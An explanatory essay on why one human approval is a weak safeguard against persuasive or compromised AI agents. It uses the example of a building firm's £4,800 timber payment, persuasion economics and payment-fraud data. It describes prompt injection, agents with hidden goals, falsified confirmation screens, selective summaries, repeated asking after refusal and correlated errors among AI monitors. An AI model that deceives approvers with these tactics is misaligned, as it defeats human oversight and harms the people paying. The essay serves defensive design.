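# Why a single human confirmation is weak against persuasive or compromised agents

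## What a confirmation step is and what it is asked to stop

A confirmation step makes a system pause and act only if a person approves. Computers have long required confirmation before deleting files, and banks before sending money. Confirmation steps are now also used with AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for example by making payments, sending messages or deleting files. How much protection a single approval gives depends heavily on where the person gets their information, and much of it comes from the agent itself.

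### One payment, from instruction to execution

Suppose the owner of a small building firm has given an agent access to the firm's email and bank account. The owner tells the agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week. The agent searches the inbox and finds a £4,800 invoice from a timber supplier, along with a later email giving the supplier's new bank details. It prepares a transfer. The owner's phone shows a request to pay £4,800 to the timber supplier, due today, with buttons to approve or decline. The owner taps approve and the bank sends the money.

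| Stage | What happens | Who controls the information |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner tells the agent to pay the week's invoices | The owner |
| Reading | The agent collects emails, invoices and web pages | Whoever wrote them, strangers included |
| Proposal | The agent picks a payee, an account and an amount, and drafts a reason | The agent |
| Screen | The owner sees the request | The agent or separate software, depending on the product |
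| Click | The owner approves or declines | The owner, who adds a single yes or no |
| Execution | An order goes to the bank | Whichever software holds the order, unless something ties the order to the screen |

The owner gives the initial instruction and answers the final confirmation request, but nearly everything in between comes from somebody else. A supplier's account number is the detail most likely to expose a fraud, but few people know one by heart, so the owner can't judge it by looking at it.

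### How current agents ask

The products of 2026 would treat the same £4,800 quite differently. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks, has its own browser in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it asks for confirmation in the chat before a payment, a booking or another step that could be hard to reverse. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting, and granting it does not remove the confirmation before a payment. For actions through connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card showing the app and the proposed action. Its buttons can include options to decline, allow this one action, or allow future actions without asking. OpenAI does not specify there whether the model or fixed software writes the card's description, which is the detail that matters most for deception.

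Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, asks for review before it makes purchases, sends messages, changes data or submits web forms, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. For browsing tasks in Chrome, Gemini may go further and hand the browser back for the user to complete a financial transaction, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases and financial transactions among the actions that Claude may not take in the browser, even if the user approves them.

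Coding agents are moving away from asking for confirmation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks before most file edits, commands and network access. But Anthropic now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines approval with a sandbox that limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The agent has to ask before it leaves the sandbox, so unusual and riskier actions still depend on approval.

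None of these companies presents the click as sufficient. Google lists several safeguards for Spark but warns that they don't guarantee protection. It calls the user's active supervision the most important protection, so it still relies heavily on the person reading the request.

### Two threats

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as private. It may follow instructions that someone has planted in a web page, file or email, which is called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. An overeager or mistaken agent has no reason to conceal what it is about to do, so a plain description of the action will often reveal the problem. But injected instructions and hidden goals can influence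 the description as well as the action.

An agent is compromised when an outsider steers it or it pursues a hidden aim, and its account of an action may then be false. For example, the owner's screen may show £4,800 going to the timber supplier while the order sent to the bank has someone else's account number or an extra zero. The agent can also show a false request without intending to, if it believes a criminal's email about new bank details.

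A persuasive agent shows the action truthfully but misleads the person about whether it is wise. For example, the payee, account and amount all match what the screen shows, but the agent adds that the timber arrived on Tuesday and that the price was the best of three quotes, when no timber came and it asked for only one quote. The owner approves the payment and later regrets it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes this danger among its ten main risks for agents as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". According to OWASP (2025), confident and polished explanations have misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

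An attacker can produce either kind of deception. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies "agent-mediated deception", in which an attacker corrupts an agent's data, memory or tools and the agent then deceives the user who trusts it. In one example, a malicious email hijacks a mail agent, which secretly sends out private data and deletes the evidence. In another, a hiring agent reads a note hidden in a résumé and biases the decision toward that candidate. The manager sees the real proposal, to hire that person, but the reason behind it is corrupt. For designing the confirmation screen, it is therefore more useful to sort deceptions by whether the person saw the action that the system then carried out than by who was behind them.

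A false screen and a false reason need different remedies. Against a false screen, designers can use a trusted display, which is a screen that software builds from the action itself and that the requester cannot alter. They can also use dynamic linking, which makes an approval valid only for the exact amount and payee shown, so nobody can swap the order after the click. Neither remedy exposes a false reason for a payment that is shown accurately. To catch that, the owner needs an independent check, which uses information that does not come from the requester. The owner could look for the timber in the yard or, if the worry is the new bank details, call the supplier on a number from an old contract.

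One drawback of these measures is false refusal, which means blocking an action that was legitimate and wanted. Anthropic's ban on purchases in the browser blocks a genuine £4,800 payment as well as a fraudulent one.

### Three levers: framing, summarizing, timing

An honest agent also influences the decision, because every request must be worded somehow, leave something out and arrive at some moment. Framing is how the agent describes the request. "Settle the overdue timber invoice" and "send £4,800 to an account this firm has never paid" can both accurately describe the same transfer, but they are likely to get different answers.

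The owner delegated the job to avoid reading forty emails, so the agent's confirmation request should leave out most of what they say. But if the request leaves out the changed bank details, it can mislead the owner even if every sentence in it is true.

Timing covers when and how often the agent asks. A request may come at 5:55 p.m. on a Friday, or be the fortieth that day. Frequent requests lead to habituation, where people pay less attention to a prompt they see repeatedly. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though the rate would also be high if most of the requests were reasonable.

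In auto mode, the model that reviews actions sees the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. When the engineers left in the prose and the tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on a test set of 52 real cases of overeager behavior. Removing the user's messages as well let the fewest dangerous actions through, but the reviewer then blocked things users had plainly asked for. The test set is small and the reviewer was a model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to people. Still, an owner who confirms a payment in a chat window has usually just read the agent's account of it, which is the kind of material Anthropic withheld from its reviewer.

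### Why bank transfer scams are a useful comparison

People were tricked into approving payments long before agents existed. A push payment is a transfer that the account holder orders, unlike a card payment, which the shop collects. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into ordering the transfer, so the criminal doesn't need to break into the account. UK losses came to £576.4 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the trade body compiles from its member banks.

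UK Finance sorts the scams into two families of four types each. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine payee, but the money goes to someone else. For example, a house buyer trying to send a deposit to a solicitor uses account details supplied by a criminal. This family includes scams in which the criminal poses as the victim's chief executive, as police or bank staff, or as a utility or government office. It also includes the invoice and mandate scam, in which the criminal poses as a supplier or tradesperson and claims that the bank details have changed, often after breaking into an email account. The timber payment follows the same pattern, except that an agent takes the bookkeeper's place.

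In the malicious payee family, the money goes where the victim intends, but the purpose is false. The victim pays for goods that never arrive, puts savings into a fictitious fund, helps an online partner who doesn't exist, or pays a fee to release a prize.

Redirection resembles the compromised agent because the money goes somewhere other than the person believes. A bank can sometimes expose the mismatch by checking that the typed payee name matches the account, a check known as Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the EU. With a malicious payee, as with a persuasive agent, the name, account and amount are all correct, so the payment passes a name check. UK Finance expects name checks and warnings to help against redirection, but it expects that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead despite warnings. This view is based on the industry's experience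 rather than a controlled test.

The match is looser for redirection. A bank's screen shows the real account number the money will go to, but the victim can't tell whose it is. A compromised agent might falsify the number too, so redirection is, if anything, the milder case.

An agent also starts with trust that a scammer usually has to win, because the user has already delegated the task to it. A criminal writing from a supplier's hacked email account starts with some of the same trust. Li and colleagues argue that once users have delegated a task, they shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" But engineers can limit what an agent is able to show and do, which no bank can do to a scammer.

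### What an approval is for

One purpose of a confirmation is to catch errors, and *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats it this way. Its model places confirmation points within a long task to minimize the expected total time, weighing the interruptions against the work a user must redo when a mistake surfaces late. In a study where 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, 81% preferred the intermediate confirmations to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The method assumes that users can find a mistake once they look, which is reasonable when nobody is hiding it.

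A confirmation step also serves to assign responsibility. Google tells users of auto browse that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed standard for purchases by agents, treats responsibility for a fraudulent or mistaken payment as unsettled among the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network. All of them can cite a recorded click as evidence of approval, even if the person who clicked understood very little of the request.

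The remaining purpose is to catch deception, and success at the other two is little evidence of success at this one. A mistaken agent has no stake in getting its request approved, and the owner may notice a wrong quantity or date on the screen. Whoever is behind a deceptive request chooses its wording, omissions and timing to get it approved. The question here is how well a single approval stops such requests.

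## What theory says a person can catch when the requester writes the question

Economists have modeled situations much like the confirmation step, in which one party wants a yes and controls what the other sees before answering. These models describe how much an attentive, rational person could catch. They leave out tiredness, haste and habituation, so a busy owner of a building firm will probably catch less.

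### How sure the person needs to be

The owner should approve a payment if the probability that it is sound is at least *t*, a threshold that depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose, for illustration, that paying a fraudulent invoice loses £4,800, while refusing a genuine one costs £200 in delay and phone calls. Then *t* is 4,800/(4,800 + 200), or 0.96.

Before reading a request, the owner assigns a probability *p* that it is genuine. If *p* is at least *t*, the certainty the owner needs to approve, a rational owner with no further information approves everything. For example, if 99 in 100 requests are genuine, an owner who needs 96% certainty can sensibly approve without reading. A requester with something to hide then does best by adding no information. If *p* is below *t*, an owner with no further information refuses everything, so the requester has to persuade them.

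### Persuading someone who knows what is going on

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far such persuasion can go. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed it and why. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that chance reaches 50%.

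The same numbers can illustrate payment requests. Of 1,000 requests, 300 are sound and 700 are bad, and the owner approves any request with at least an even chance of being sound. (That threshold makes sense if approving a bad request is as harmful as refusing a sound one.) The owner would refuse all 1,000 with no information and approve only the 300 sound ones with complete information. But the requester can get more approved by choosing a lenient test that all the sound requests and 300 of the bad ones pass. The owner knows that a passing request has a 50% chance of being sound, which just meets the threshold, and so approves all 600, half of which are bad.

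The owner approves at most a share *p*/*t* of the requests, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Evidence that makes the owner more confident about some requests has to make the owner less confident about others, so the average belief over all requests stays at *p*. Every approved request needs a belief of at least *t*. If the owner approves a share *q* of the requests, then *q* × *t* can't exceed *p*, so *q* can't exceed *p*/*t*. To reach this limit, the requester makes sure that the refused requests are certainly bad and that the owner's belief in each approved one is exactly *t*.

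At that limit the bad share of approvals is 1 − *t*, so a demanding owner gets some protection. At a bar of 0.96, only 4% of approvals would be bad. On balance, though, the information is still worth nothing to the owner, and the requester gets the whole benefit. In the example, refusing everything would be right 700 times in 1,000. Following the lenient test is also right 700 times, with 300 sound approvals and 400 refusals.

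An agent can easily choose a lenient test. To check the timber supplier's new bank details, it could call the number on an old contract or reply to the email that announced the change. If a criminal wrote that email, the same criminal will receive the reply and confirm the details. The agent could then truthfully report that "the sender confirmed the details in writing", even though the test was nearly worthless.

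### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the requester reports the outcome honestly and that the approver knows how the requester designed the test. The table uses the same 1,000 illustrative requests and 50% bar, and changes only what the owner sees and knows.

| What the owner sees and knows | Approved | Bad ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
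| Every relevant fact | 300 | 0 |
| An honest report of a test that the requester designed; the owner knows the design | 600 | 300 |
| Bare assurances; the owner knows that the requester always wants approval | 0 | 0 |
| Bare assurances; the owner takes them for the result of a strict and honest test | 1,000 | 700 |

Scam victims are usually in the position of the owner in the last row. A person who believes the caller works for the bank is wrong about where the information comes from and what would have changed it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game between rational players, so *p*/*t* is an upper limit for all of those games. The limit does not hold for someone who is wrong about the game. The owner in the last row makes the right decision only 300 times in 1,000, far worse than by refusing everything. Kamenica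 and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be involved.

The honesty assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the sender may conceal results as long as whatever it does report is verifiable. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which a sender does equally well without committing to a reporting rule in advance.

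In the basic model, the owner also has no information except what the requester arranged. This is the easiest assumption for a designer to break. Since the owner is equally inclined to approve or refuse every request they approve, even a little extra evidence is useful. Suppose the owner phones the supplier before every approval, and the call exposes four in five bad requests and never flags a sound one. Of the 300 bad requests that pass the lenient test, only 60 now get through. A requester who expects the call may drop the test and submit everything, but then the call stops 560 of the 700 bad requests and 140 get through, which is still less than half of the original 300.

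### Words that cost nothing

An agent's explanation on a confirmation screen often has no evidence attached. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk between rational people can still carry information if their interests are close enough. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and can reveal more when their interests are closer.

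Suppose the firm needs between £0 and £10,000 of timber, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows the exact need but would like the owner to order £1,000 too much. If the owner believed exact figures, the agent would add £1,000 to each. The agent can credibly tell the owner only whether the need is below or above £3,000, and the owner then orders £1,500 or £6,500. When the need is exactly £3,000, the agent would like an order of £4,000, which is equally far from both orders, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the agent wanted an excess of £2,500 or more, the owner could learn nothing from its report. The amounts are invented, and the results come from a formula in Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT lecture notes. The formula assumes that both sides dislike large errors much more than small ones.

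A request to approve or decline is a harder case because a deceptive requester wants approval whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk then conveys no information. If a phrase such as "I have verified this supplier" made approval more likely, every requester would use it, and it would no longer distinguish good requests from bad ones. A rational owner who suspects this ignores the explanation.

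Ignoring the agent's explanation protects the owner only when *p* is below *t*. If 99% of requests are genuine and the owner must be 96% sure to approve one, an owner who disregards everything the agent says will still approve every request. To reject any of them, the owner needs some other source of information.

However, a requester can credibly compare several options when it doesn't care which one the person picks. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the literature, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. By the same logic, an agent with no stake in either of two timber merchants can credibly rank them, but its assurance that the firm needs timber at all is much less credible.

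### Facts that the person can check

Selective silence works much less well when the person can check claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose closed box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who promises nothing presumably has an empty box. Buyers who reason this way assume the worst case consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller's best policy is to disclose everything.

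Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several facts about a product but cannot misreport them. A similarly sceptical reader of a payment request would notice that "the firm has paid this supplier before" leaves open whether it has ever paid this account, and would treat the account as new until something on the screen showed otherwise. Unlike disbelief in cheap talk, this scepticism works even when most requests are genuine, because the missing fact is evidence against the particular request.

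But the buyer's skepticism only works if the buyer can tell that the seller is withholding something. In Milgrom's basic model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an owner can't verify that statement from an agent. An honest agent that never looked up the account's history will leave it out of the request, and so will a compromised agent that is hiding it. An owner who refuses every request that omits the history will turn away some genuine payments.

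Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to the limit. A persuasive agent can do much the same with a summary. If it has 40 facts about a purchase and room for three, it can pick the best three without stating anything false. A rational reader infers that the other 37 are no better than the weakest one shown, while a naive reader takes the three as typical. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) therefore models naive and sophisticated readers separately when an algorithm chooses which facts to highlight. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a sender who wants to deny a real causal link can't persuade a sophisticated receiver but may persuade a naive one.

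*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Most agents fall somewhere between them, because an owner could check many of an agent's claims against an email or a delivery note but rarely has the time.

### What the screen needs to contain

These results suggest that the person who designs the confirmation screen should decide what appears on it, because an agent can fill limited space with good news. For a payment, the screen could have fixed fields, such as the account number, the date the firm first paid that account, and any recent change to the supplier's details. If the agent left out the account's history, the owner would see a blank field, rather than having to notice the omission in a paragraph the agent wrote.

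The entries should also be specific enough to check. Grossman notes that a patient can verify a doctor's medical school and class standing, but nobody can verify a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, the owner can check "11 payments to this account since 2023" but not "trusted supplier". If software fetches the payment count from the bank's records, the agent can't choose a lenient test. The agent's explanation can stay on the screen, but the owner should be able to see that the agent wrote it.

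Even a trusted display of the amount and account may omit the facts that show a payment is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A £4,800 transfer to the right timber supplier looks fine until the owner learns that the firm paid the same invoice last week. The screen therefore has to show some history, but each added field competes for the owner's attention, which is limited in Milgrom's model.

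### When harmful requests are rare

A stricter owner also refuses more genuine requests. The number of genuine requests refused for each harmful one caught depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that the owner catches half of these and mistakenly refuses 5% of the rest.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
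| Legitimate | 940.5 | 49.5 | 990 |
| Total | 945.5 | 54.5 | 1,000 |

Five harmful requests pass. Only five of the 54.5 refusals are right, about one in eleven. To the owner, the confirmation step looks like a nuisance that blocks ten harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, about one refusal in a hundred would be right.

The refusals can still be worthwhile. With the costs assumed earlier, the five correct refusals save £24,000 and the 49.5 false refusals cost £9,900. The step would lose money if each false refusal cost more than about £485. No formula gives that cost, but experiments can measure it for particular designs. Cutting the false refusal rate from 5% to 1% would also raise the share of refusals that are correct to about one in three.

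The owner in this example approves about 95% of requests, roughly the rate among Claude Code's users. The approval rate is a poor measure of protection, because an owner who declined about 5% of requests at random, without reading them, would have the same rate and would catch about one harmful request in twenty.

### Asking again

The arithmetic so far covers an agent that makes each harmful request only once. But an agent can ask again after a refusal, perhaps with a different explanation. If a person approves a harmful request with probability *a* each time, and the agent asks *n* times, the chance that the person refuses every time is (1 − *a*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, that chance is 0.65. To keep it at 10% over ten requests, the person would have to approve each one with a probability of about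 1%.

The formula assumes that answers are independent, with the same probability of approval whatever the earlier answers were. People differ, so repetition is less effective than the formula suggests. If one person in ten always falls for a particular story and the other nine never do, asking the same person ten times succeeds no more often than asking once. If half of all people never approve and the other half approve each request with probability 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but ten requests to the same person succeed 45% of the time instead of 65%.

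Refusing a request can also change *a* for later ones. It will fall for people who grow suspicious and rise for those who wear down. If *a* starts at 0.1 and rises by two percentage points with each request, the chance of at least one approval in ten requests is 88%. A requester that learns from each refusal what the person objected to could also raise *a*. The designer can limit this risk by making a refusal final, or by having the system show that the owner has already declined the same payment three times.

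### When two checks are better than one

If one check misses half of the harmful requests, adding a second check that also misses half should let only a quarter through. In the example of 1,000 requests, 2.5 harmful ones would pass instead of five. But if either check can block a payment, false refusals would nearly double, from 49.5 to about 97.

The multiplication is again valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the owner and the bookkeeper both read the agent's summary, and the summary leaves out the changed bank details. They are likely to miss the same requests, and in the extreme case the second approval adds nothing. If the bookkeeper called the supplier instead, that check would use information the agent couldn't influence, and it would fail for different reasons.

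The same problem arises when one person treats related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose a request has a 30% chance of being sound, and a piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if it is. That evidence raises the chance to 56%, and three independent pieces of the same strength would raise it to 92%. But if an invoice, an email and a web page all come from the same criminal, they amount to one piece, and an owner who counts three will put the chance at 92% when it should be 56%. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove that, in their model, a sender with an unlimited number of signals can lead someone who makes this mistake to any belief. The order of the signals doesn't matter in that model. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies people who misjudge even a single message, and for them order does matter.

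A second AI model used as the extra check may be less independent than it appears. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two checks each missed half of the harmful requests and their misses correlated at 0.77, about 44% of those requests would get past both, rather than the 25% expected if the misses were independent. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 0.77 comes from forecasting, a different task.

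Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

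Better models may not help with this either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. None of these tests involved a request written to deceive. If an attacker finds wording that fools one model, it might be less effective against a second, or it might exploit a weakness that both share.

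The information a check uses can matter as much as who performs it. Two different models that both read the agent's summary of the timber payment are missing the same fact. A simple lookup of whether the firm has ever paid that account could catch the request that both models let through.

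## What payment fraud figures show about approval under deception

The models above assume careful, rational approvers, whereas bank records cover ordinary people who approved payments while someone was deceiving them. UK Finance counted 519,433 fraudulent payments across 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. Its members have recorded about 2.3 million such payments since 2020. About 79% of the 2025 payments went through mobile banking, so the typical approval was probably a few taps on a phone, much like the building firm owner's.

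A case means one defrauded account, so a victim who pays from two accounts counts twice. UK Finance includes a case only if money was lost. The average loss per case was about £2,300, but averages by type of scam ranged from £671 for purchase scams to just over £28,000 for CEO fraud. Invoice and mandate scams, which the timber payment resembles, affected 1,217 business accounts in 2025, with an average loss of about £23,000. UK Finance notes that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

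According to UK Finance figures reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP losses rose 22% to £316 million in the first six months of 2026 compared with the same period of 2025, and cases rose 25% to 138,345.

### Redirection fell and false purposes grew

Of UK Finance's two families of scam, redirected payments have declined since 2020 and payments for a false purpose have grown. The table totals the losses UK Finance reported for the four scam types in each family.

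| Year | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee | Redirection's share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £201m | 52% |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m | 49% |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m | 50% |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m | 43% |
| 2024 | £160m | £324m | 33% |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m | 24% |

Malicious payee losses rose 35% in 2025, and all four types of scam in this category reached their highest recorded level. Investment scams alone accounted for £221.5 million, more than all redirection scams combined. In the first half of 2026, investment, purchase and advance fee scams made up about 72% of losses, excluding romance scams.

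The falling share overstates redirection's decline because malicious payee losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, while redirection losses fell 37%. If malicious payee losses had stayed at their 2020 level, redirection would still have made up about 41% of the total in 2025.

Most of the money now goes to malicious payees, who deceive people much as a persuasive agent would. This suggests that fixing the confirmation screen would still leave a large problem with agents.

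### How far checks and warnings explain the shift

UK Finance attributes the shift partly to payee-name checks and warnings, which it believes work better against redirection. It adds that investment scams often start with small payments. These don't look unusual to the bank, and they make the larger ones that follow harder to detect.

This is plausible, but the redirection scams didn't all fall by similar amounts, as they might have if a name check were the main cause. Between 2020 and 2025, cases in which the criminal posed as police or bank staff fell 72% and invoice and mandate cases fell 51%, but cases in which the criminal posed as some other organisation, such as a utility or a government department, fell only 7%. UK Finance says that advertising campaigns, as well as messages and warnings during payment, probably contributed to the steepest fall by teaching customers how real banks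 behave. The campaigns would then be a kind of independent check, because a customer who has learned that banks don't ask people to move money to a "safe account" has information that the caller didn't supply.

Criminals may also have changed tactics. Total losses were almost the same in 2022 and 2024, at about £485 million, but losses from redirection fell by £80 million while those from malicious payee fraud rose by £79 million, as one would expect if criminals had moved from one kind of scam to the other. Name checks could be the reason they moved, which would be consistent with UK Finance's explanation. But they could also have moved because fake adverts on social media are a cheap way to find victims, in which case redirection would have declined with or without the checks. Yearly totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

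Late reporting is a more serious complication. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what happened. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 therefore come from payments made in earlier years. In July 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator published a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics that counted payments by the date the victim made them. It found that APP fraud fell by £73 million in the year after reimbursement became mandatory in October 2024, compared with April to December 2023. The study concluded that the UK's policies had reduced losses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

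Responding to the study, UK Finance (2026) argued that counting by payment date misses scams whose victims haven't yet noticed them. That seems right, so the two counts err in opposite directions. The count by payment date is too low for recent months, and the count by confirmation date mixes old scams with new ones, so neither gives an accurate count of the people scams deceived in 2025.

Late reporting can explain only part of the growth, though. Investment and romance scams account for about £71 million of the £113 million rise in malicious payee losses in 2025. The other £42 million or so came from purchase and advance fee scams, which victims usually discover sooner because the goods or the prize never arrive. A constant reporting delay would also only shift growth to a later year. For reported losses to rise without a rise in actual losses, the delay would have to change or more victims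 would have to come forward. The prospect of a refund may have encouraged some victims to report.

Which?, a consumer organisation, points to a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers within the same bank and abroad, which the mandatory reimbursement scheme doesn't cover. The number of these transfers did rise steeply in 2025, but they accounted for only £22 million of the £92 million increase in APP losses. Most of the increase came through Faster Payments, the ordinary UK system for instant transfers. Which? also blames scams that use AI, but UK Finance's categories don't distinguish them, so its figures can't be used to test that claim.

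On balance, the data are consistent with name checks and warnings working better against redirected payments than against payments made for a false purpose. The data don't show how much of the decline these measures caused.

### The same person approves again

In 2025, more than half of fraudulent payments came from accounts that had already sent money in the same scam. Subtracting the number of cases from the number of payments gives 271,363 such payments. The average number of payments per case varies.

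| Scam type | Payments per case, 2020 | Payments per case, 2025 | Average loss per case, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 5.7 | 9.7 | £6,200 |
| Investment | 2.4 | 3.8 | £14,900 |
| Advance fee | 1.7 | 3.5 | £2,400 |
| Police or bank impersonation | 1.9 | 3.2 | £9,200 |
| Other impersonation | 1.7 | 1.7 | £2,000 |
| Invoice and mandate | 1.3 | 1.6 | £17,900 |
| Purchase | 1.3 | 1.5 | £670 |
| CEO | 1.4 | 1.3 | £28,400 |

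Romance scams have the most payments per case because the criminal builds trust over a long period, usually starting with small amounts. A purchase scam often ends after one payment, when the seller disappears. Victims of police or bank impersonation, a form of redirection, made more than three payments on average, so repeated approval also occurs in scams that don't rely on a false purpose. A few victims who paid dozens of times could raise these averages considerably.

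The romance scam figures allow a rough estimate of how often a later confirmation stopped a scam. About 90% of romance scam payments were followed by another from the same account. The other 10% were the last, which could be because the victim refused the next request, ran out of money or found out the truth, or because the bank stepped in. If every one of these scams ended with a refusal, and one refusal was always enough to end it, then people who had already paid once refused only about one in ten later requests. The true rate could be lower, because many scams ended for other reasons. It could also be higher, because some victims probably refused a request and gave in when the criminal asked again, and nobody counted those refusals. The same calculation gives about one in four for investment scams. It is of little use for purchase scams, because the criminal often never asks for a second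 payment.

Requiring confirmation before every payment gives less protection than the number of confirmations suggests, because the same false belief lies behind each approval. If the building firm's owner believes that a fictitious supplier is genuine, the owner will approve ten invoices with hardly any more scrutiny in total than one. An earlier payment may even make the next look safer, because the account is no longer new. A screen that displays "11 payments to this account since 2023" would reassure the owner even if all 11 payments were fraudulent.

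Payments per case rose between 2020 and 2025 for six of the eight scam types, while the average fraudulent payment fell from about £1,720 to £1,110. Criminals may be asking for less at a time to avoid attention. Late reporting could also contribute, since victims can make more payments when a scam runs longer before they notice it.

### Strong authentication and the manipulated payer

A confirmation step is often expected to establish both that the right person is approving and that this person has not been deceived. European payment fraud figures separate these two problems. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, with some exemptions. The payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a registered phone and a fingerprint. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) track the results across the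 European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that authenticated card payments had lower fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. Payments abroad differ in other ways too, so authentication may not explain the whole gap. But most card fraud involves a criminal using someone else's card or card details, which authentication was built to stop.

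The pattern is different for credit transfers, which are payments that account holders send from their bank accounts and therefore include APP fraud. Fraudulent credit transfers amounted to €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24% from 2023. According to the report's summary, more than half of that value involved manipulation of the payer, in which the criminal persuaded the account holder to make the payment. In the detailed analysis, the share was 74% in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. By number of transfers, it rose from 55% to 71%. In these cases, the right person passed the authentication and the approval was technically genuine.

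Authenticated credit transfers had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be because banks apply authentication more often to large or risky transfers, which would have more fraud anyway. Still, authentication can't do much when a criminal has tricked the payer into completing it.

The European data also include "modification of a payment order", in which the criminal alters a payment that the customer has issued, much as a compromised agent might. This category made up about 1% or 2% of credit transfer fraud by value between 2022 and 2024. The same EU rules introduced dynamic linking to prevent such changes. The small share may mean that dynamic linking works well, or that criminals find it easier to persuade people than to tamper with their orders. The data begin after the rules took effect, so they can't show whether the share fell. They also don't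 divide manipulated payers into redirection and malicious payee cases, so they can't confirm the British shift between the two.

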